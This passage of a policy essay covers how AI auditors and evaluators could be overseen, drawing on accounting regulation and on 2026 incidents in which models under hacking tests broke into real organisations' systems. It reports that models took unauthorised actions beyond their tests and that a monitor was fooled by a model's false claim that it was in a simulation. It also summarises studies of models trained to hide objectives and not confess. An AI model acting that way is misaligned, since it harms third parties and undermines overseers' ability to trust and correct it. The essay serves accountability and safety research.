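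A badge can mislead people even if the auditor deserves it. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, the non-profit behind SB 813, points out that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, and concludes that evaluation has to be continuous. A yearly audit can't keep up with a developer that changes its models every few weeks. California also requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising, but the statement that the state does not endorse them appears on the agency's website, so many clients will see the number without reading the statement.

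A certificate could solve part of this problem by naming the exact model version, the assurance level and an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. For example, if a company certified in March replaced its safety filter in April, the part of the certificate that relied on the old filter would lapse in April. This would work only if the company had to report such changes or the auditor could detect them.

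The most serious risk is that a weak scheme would protect companies more than the public, as early versions of SB 813 could have done. At first, the bill would have let a developer defend itself against an injury lawsuit by showing that its model was certified at the time. Legislators then weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Developers would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by their models would have borne the consequences of the certifier's mistakes.

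Supporters of such protections can reply that few companies will join a voluntary scheme without some reward. The enacted law offers much less protection. A court may consider an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to hire an IVO in California, but also less reason to choose a bad one. Illinois avoids this trade-off by making audits compulsory, so it does not need to offer companies legal protection to get them to take part. The federal draft would also make audits compulsory, but IAPP reports that it would shield IVOs from liability. That could persuade more audit firms to take on risky clients, but it would also remove one of the few ways to hold careless auditors accountable. Accountability would then depend largely on whether CAISI was willing to revoke licences.

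## How the auditors' own work can be checked

A licence or accreditation shows that an auditor met certain conditions before it started work, but it is weaker evidence of the quality of any particular audit. Evaluators make mistakes, and two serious ones came to light in the summer of 2026, when AI models under test reached real computer systems unrelated to the tests.

### Two tests that went wrong

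Irregular, a security company, builds simulated computer networks in which developers test how well their models can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a setup error in some of these tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but its machines were connected to the internet. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed the open connection.

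The error went unnoticed for months. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its old test runs. Anthropic started the search on July 23, found the three incidents by the next day and published its account on July 30. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator Irregular explains that its engineers invented a company name for one scenario and that their background check missed a real website with the same name. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. It reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It now plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to check invented names again before every run.

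The UK institute's mistake was different because it had connected its test to the internet on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and the models needed to download tools. Errors in some of the task instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One model targeted a public software project, whose maintainer refused the change it proposed. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

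AISI's security team discovered the problem on July 28, three days after it began, when its general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped the test within an hour. In its report, published on August 4, the institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Evaluators can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. It had also begun looking for incidents like Anthropic's in its own tests, and an initial scan found none.

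All these organisations deserve credit for reporting on themselves. An evaluator that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report, so the public record probably makes careful evaluators look worse than careless ones.

### Reading the files

The simplest way to check an audit is to read the auditor's files. For an AI audit, these would include the test plan, the software settings, the logs, and notes from interviews with the developer's staff. From these files, an inspector can see whether the auditor did what it promised and whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

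Inspectors usually read a sample of the files, which tends to catch common mistakes but miss rare ones. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search had gone wrong. An inspector who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of picking at least one of those six. The open internet connection was much easier to find than the break-ins, because an inspector could have found it by testing the network settings, without reading any transcripts.

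Software can read every file, but it makes mistakes. In its first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up no further cases of similar severity.

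An AI reader may also accept false claims from the model it is checking. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the July incidents. They would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. An inspector who uses AI to read an auditor's files therefore needs to test that AI as well.

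### Repeating the work

In re-performance, a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access the first auditor had. This can expose mistakes that don't show in a well-organized audit file, such as a conclusion that depended on one result that occurred by chance.

For example, Anthropic took a second look at its own incidents. In July, the company was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Researchers later restarted that model from different points in the same run, and in most of the new attempts it kept attacking. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

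Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. It first called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what a model wrote. The first account took a week and the second more than a month, which is a reason to treat very quick audits as provisional.

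METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. It covers interviews with staff and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was preparing for this investigation, so the prospect of an independent investigation can be useful even before the investigators start work.

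If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, repeating all of it costs about another $1 million and takes up the time of scarce specialists. An overseer could save money by repeating only part of each audit, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated a fifth of the pollution readings. It could regrade some transcripts, rerun the tests that mattered most to the conclusion and interview a few of the same employees.

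A second team that copies the first audit too closely can also repeat its mistakes. If a team had rerun Irregular's test with the same settings, it would have had the same open connection, and the models it tested might have broken into the same company. A second team should therefore have the same access to the developer's models as the first, but design some of its own tests.

### Comparing auditors

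Two auditors can examine the same system independently and compare their findings. If they disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, or the question is harder than either auditor implied.

Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 transcripts and each marks 10 as dangerous. If they marked them at random, they would still agree on about 82, because most transcripts would get a "safe" from both:

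0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the auditors agree on 90 transcripts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Despite their 90% agreement, the auditors flagged only five of the same transcripts, and each flagged five more that the other passed.

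Auditors can also agree because they share a mistake. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI and Meta have said their models also reached the internet during tests by Irregular. Three competing developers had relied on the same supplier, so similar results from all three would have been poor evidence that the tests were sound. Agreement is stronger evidence when the auditors use different software, test items and staff.

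### Planted flaws

A planted-flaw test checks an auditor's findings against a known answer, whereas inspection and re-performance rely on other people's judgement. Researchers train a defect into a model, give the model to the auditor and see whether the auditor finds the defect.

To test human auditing teams, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in AI training, and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

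Three out of four is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result is compatible with almost any detection rate. An auditor needs many more trials to prove itself. If its true detection rate is p, it will find every flaw in n independent trials with probability pⁿ. At a rate of exactly 80%:

- 13 catches in 13 trials have a probability of 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%
- 14 catches in 14 trials have a probability of 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%

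An auditor must catch all 14 flaws in 14 trials to show, at 95% confidence, that its detection rate is above 80%. With one miss it would need 22 trials, and with two misses it would need 30. An auditor that finds 90% of flaws has only a 23% chance of passing the 14-trial test, so an overseer would do better to plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

Large auditing tests are easier to run with AI investigators. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery of the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, an agent based on the relatively small model Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at questioning each model with each set of tools. It made up to ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

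With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The same tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaw from documents that described it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training.

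Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. A method meant to push the models towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%. Summaries of conversations from Petri reduced it slightly, to 30.9%, but helped with particular flaws. With Petri, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. Its successes with models that had a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. An auditor's detection rate can therefore depend heavily on which flaws the examiner chose to plant.

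Every one of the 56 models had a flaw, so these rates do not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. An official test for auditors would need to include some models without flaws, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. It would also need new models each time, because auditors can practise on the ones that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

A high score would still not prove that an auditor can find flaws that arise on their own. Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and a future model might hide its aims better than one trained to keep a secret. A low score is more informative, since an auditor that misses simple planted flaws will probably miss subtler ones.

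The method could also be used on things other than models, such as test networks. An overseer could give an evaluator a network with an internet connection that should have been closed. The connection would lead only to a dummy website, and the overseer would see whether anyone noticed it before the test began.

### Liability for false assurance

Courts can punish careless auditors after the damage has happened. An auditor that might have to compensate people who relied on its report has a financial reason to do the work properly.

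Courts have long worried about how far this liability should extend. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, an accounting firm had approved the accounts of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender that had relied on those accounts sued the firm. The court held that the firm was not liable to the lender for negligence, because a careless mistake could otherwise expose accountants to unlimited claims from strangers. It did let the lender pursue a fraud claim, which could apply to accountants who did not genuinely believe what they certified. Some American courts have since allowed negligence claims from people the auditor knew would rely on its report.

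Under the stricter rule, a business that chose an AI model because of a favourable audit might have no claim against the auditor unless the auditor had acted almost dishonestly. Someone harmed by the model who had never read the audit would have an even weaker case. Legislators could make auditors liable to both, but they would probably also need to require auditors to carry insurance, because an auditor with $5 million in assets can't pay for a $1 billion accident.

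Liability may also make auditors' reports vaguer. A precise statement, such as "the model complied with fewer than 1% of these requests", is much easier to prove false than "we noted no material concerns", so auditors who fear lawsuits will tend to prefer the second. A law could counter this by requiring specific findings and by protecting auditors who followed a recognised method and disclosed their doubts.

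### Public criticism

Anyone can criticise an auditor publicly without a licence or a lawsuit, but they need enough information to do so. After Irregular published its account, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular had not given the total number of incidents, their dates, or the names of the people responsible for the fixes. Woodward also noticed that the account suggested different causes for the clash of names. "Human oversight" implies that somebody could have caught the clash, while a warning about newly created websites implies that it might have arisen later. Only the second explanation would have called for the repeated checks that Irregular promised.

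The Record contrasted this with AISI's report, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave times. Outsiders still could not rerun AISI's test, but they could check whether the account was consistent and hold the institute to its promises.

Critics also make mistakes. The Record reported that Irregular's post did not say whether the affected third parties had been told. The post now says they were, so either the reporter overlooked the sentence or Irregular added it later. Anyone can find the discrepancy by comparing the article with the post, since both are public.

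### The American accounting overseer

The main proposal for supervising AI auditors is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American accounting firms had mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both companies, and gave it a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed.

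The PCAOB is a private non-profit supervised by a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and standards. Only two members may be, or have been, certified public accountants. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so no accounting firm can weaken it by refusing to pay.

Each year, the board inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the files and question the auditors to decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not normally repeat the audit. The published report describes the deficient audits without naming the clients. The board publishes its criticisms of how the firm manages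 quality only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. In a deficient audit, the auditor has not done enough to know whether the company's accounts are right, though they may be. The rate among all audits may well be lower, since inspectors look for risky audits. Still, these rates are high for a mature profession after two decades of inspections, and AI auditors will probably do no better at first.

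Rates alone can't show whether inspections help, because inspectors may become stricter while auditors improve. Some foreign governments had refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these firms with auditors open to inspection. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These are indirect measures of audit quality, and countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways.

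Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that inspections reached different firms at different times. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit reports once its auditor was under the new system, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Investors' trust does not prove that the figures were accurate, but the two studies used different methods and found consistent results.

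### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

An inspection works less well if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing poorly in inspections, and it recruited staff from the PCAOB. According to the SEC's 2019 settlement with the firm, a former PCAOB employee who joined KPMG in 2015 brought confidential information about planned inspections. An employee still at the board, who hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists of planned inspections.

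Senior staff at KPMG used the lists to review the chosen audits again and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017, a KPMG partner who had received advance warning reported the scheme within the firm. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had been sharing answers to internal training exams, including some exams that the SEC had required the firm to hold.

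The lists could improve KPMG's inspection results without improving its ordinary audits. The PCAOB found out because someone inside the firm objected, not through its own inspections. This is a strong argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI auditors and at whatever body oversees them.

### An oversight board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB. This non-profit could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, which would give it legitimacy, and its independence from the civil service should let it keep up with the industry. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund a public analysis of how good existing audits are. This could start without a new law, but some of the money would come from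 the companies whose auditors were being examined.

Illinois will let a developer restrict copying and note-taking, so an auditor's file may not contain the evidence for its most important finding. A board inspector who could read only the file would have to take the auditor's word for that finding. The board would therefore also need a legal right to see the material the auditor saw, at the developer's offices and under the same duty of secrecy.

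Funding a board should be fairly easy. A board with 30 employees who cost $400,000 each would spend $12 million a year, or $2 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. That is much less than the $10–50 million per company that Koivula and Tlaie proposed for the assessments themselves. The fee should be compulsory, as the PCAOB's is.

Finding suitable board members would be harder. The PCAOB limits how many of its board members can be accountants, which keeps the profession from controlling its own overseer. An AI board could set a similar limit on people from developers and audit firms, and require all members to sell any shares in AI companies. But most experts in this small field have such ties, and a board without these experts might not understand the audits. One compromise would be to give outsiders the majority of votes and hire technical staff from the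 field. Those staff would be barred from job talks and, to avoid a repeat of KPMG's recruitment from the PCAOB, would have to wait before joining a firm they had inspected.

A secret inspection list would be of little use with so few audits. If six developers each have one audit a year and the board inspects three, every auditor already knows it has a 50% chance of inspection. The board could inspect all six instead. There would then be no list to steal, though the board should still keep secret which parts of each audit it would repeat.

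Revoking an auditor's accreditation could also be difficult in a small market. If only three firms could do the most demanding audits, removing one might leave a developer unable to obey the law, and everyone would know the board was reluctant to act. The board would need milder penalties it could use without hesitation, such as fines, supervised improvement or a public notice that a particular audit was unreliable.

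Government approval brings a risk of political control. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the proposal. Politicians may have good reasons to replace an overseer that performs badly, but they could also use that power to protect a favoured company.

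### Who checks public evaluators

A government institute depends on the government rather than on developers' fees. The clearest example is the American centre, CAISI, which the federal draft bill would make responsible for licensing private auditors.

On November 8, 2026, ABC News published an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI, which formally belongs to the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might politicise decisions or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

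The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Instead, it sent a statement saying that President Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the new arrangement.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, had earlier described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a Commerce Department official, the commerce secretary had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. The change in reporting lines therefore looks real, and the department may have agreed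 to it. None of these reports shows that anyone altered a test result.

The pause in publication is probably more damaging, because outsiders can't tell whether officials have interfered with unpublished reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration carried out an executive order. But in July the centre and the UK institute released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

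In a letter of August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had lost two directors since April and why it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study these subjects and publish its findings as appropriate. Khanna asked for an answer by September 1, but no public reply seems to have appeared. His letter first describes the second director as having resigned, but later cites press reports that the White House had ousted him.

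Legislators could protect a public evaluator by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish each report, or its reasons for withholding one, by a deadline. They could also ask outsiders to check its work. AISI, a government institute, has said it intends to have METR, a non-profit, review its July incident. Institutes in different countries could also repeat some of each other's tests, so that a minister who wanted a more flattering result would have to persuade a foreign government as well.

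### Whether every checker needs a checker

Sceptics can object that overseeing auditors requires an endless chain of overseers. If auditors need an overseer because they make mistakes and have conflicts of interest, that overseer needs one for the same reasons, and so on.

The series of checks on an audit can stop when another layer would catch too few mistakes to justify its cost, because no layer has to be perfect. Suppose an audit misses 20% of serious problems and each further check finds 80% of what remains. One check reduces the share missed to 4%, and a second reduces it to 0.8%. If the first check costs a tenth as much as the audit, and each later check costs a tenth as much as the one before, even an endless series would add only about 11% to the cost of the audit.

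This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose 10% of the problems can't be detected by any of the checkers because they all use the same methods, and that the audit and each later check find 80% of the detectable problems that remain. The share missed is then 28% after the audit, 13.6% after one check and 10.7% after two. Adding more similar checkers never brings it below 10%. A checker with different methods, skills and interests would be more useful than another layer of the same kind.

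Checkers can also check one another instead of forming a chain, so none needs authority over the rest. This happened after the 2026 incidents, when Anthropic found a mistake in an evaluator's test, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic, AISI asked METR to review its own work, and journalists questioned Irregular's account. Each had some reason to examine the others closely.

Mutual checks can fail when the parties have a common interest in leniency. Deloitte approved Andersen's work at a time when accounting firms checked one another, and a firm that criticised a rival could expect criticism in return. AI evaluators also share donors, former employers and software. Mutual checking therefore works best when it includes people with little to gain from leniency, such as a rival developer, a foreign institute or a journalist.

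Public methods let outsiders check auditors' work without an invitation. Anyone can read Inspect's code, rerun a public Petri scenario or investigate the models in AuditBench, and a student who finds a mistake can prove it without accreditation. This does not work for confidential evidence. Outsiders could not have examined Irregular's network settings or Anthropic's transcripts, so the few organisations allowed to see such material still need formal inspection.
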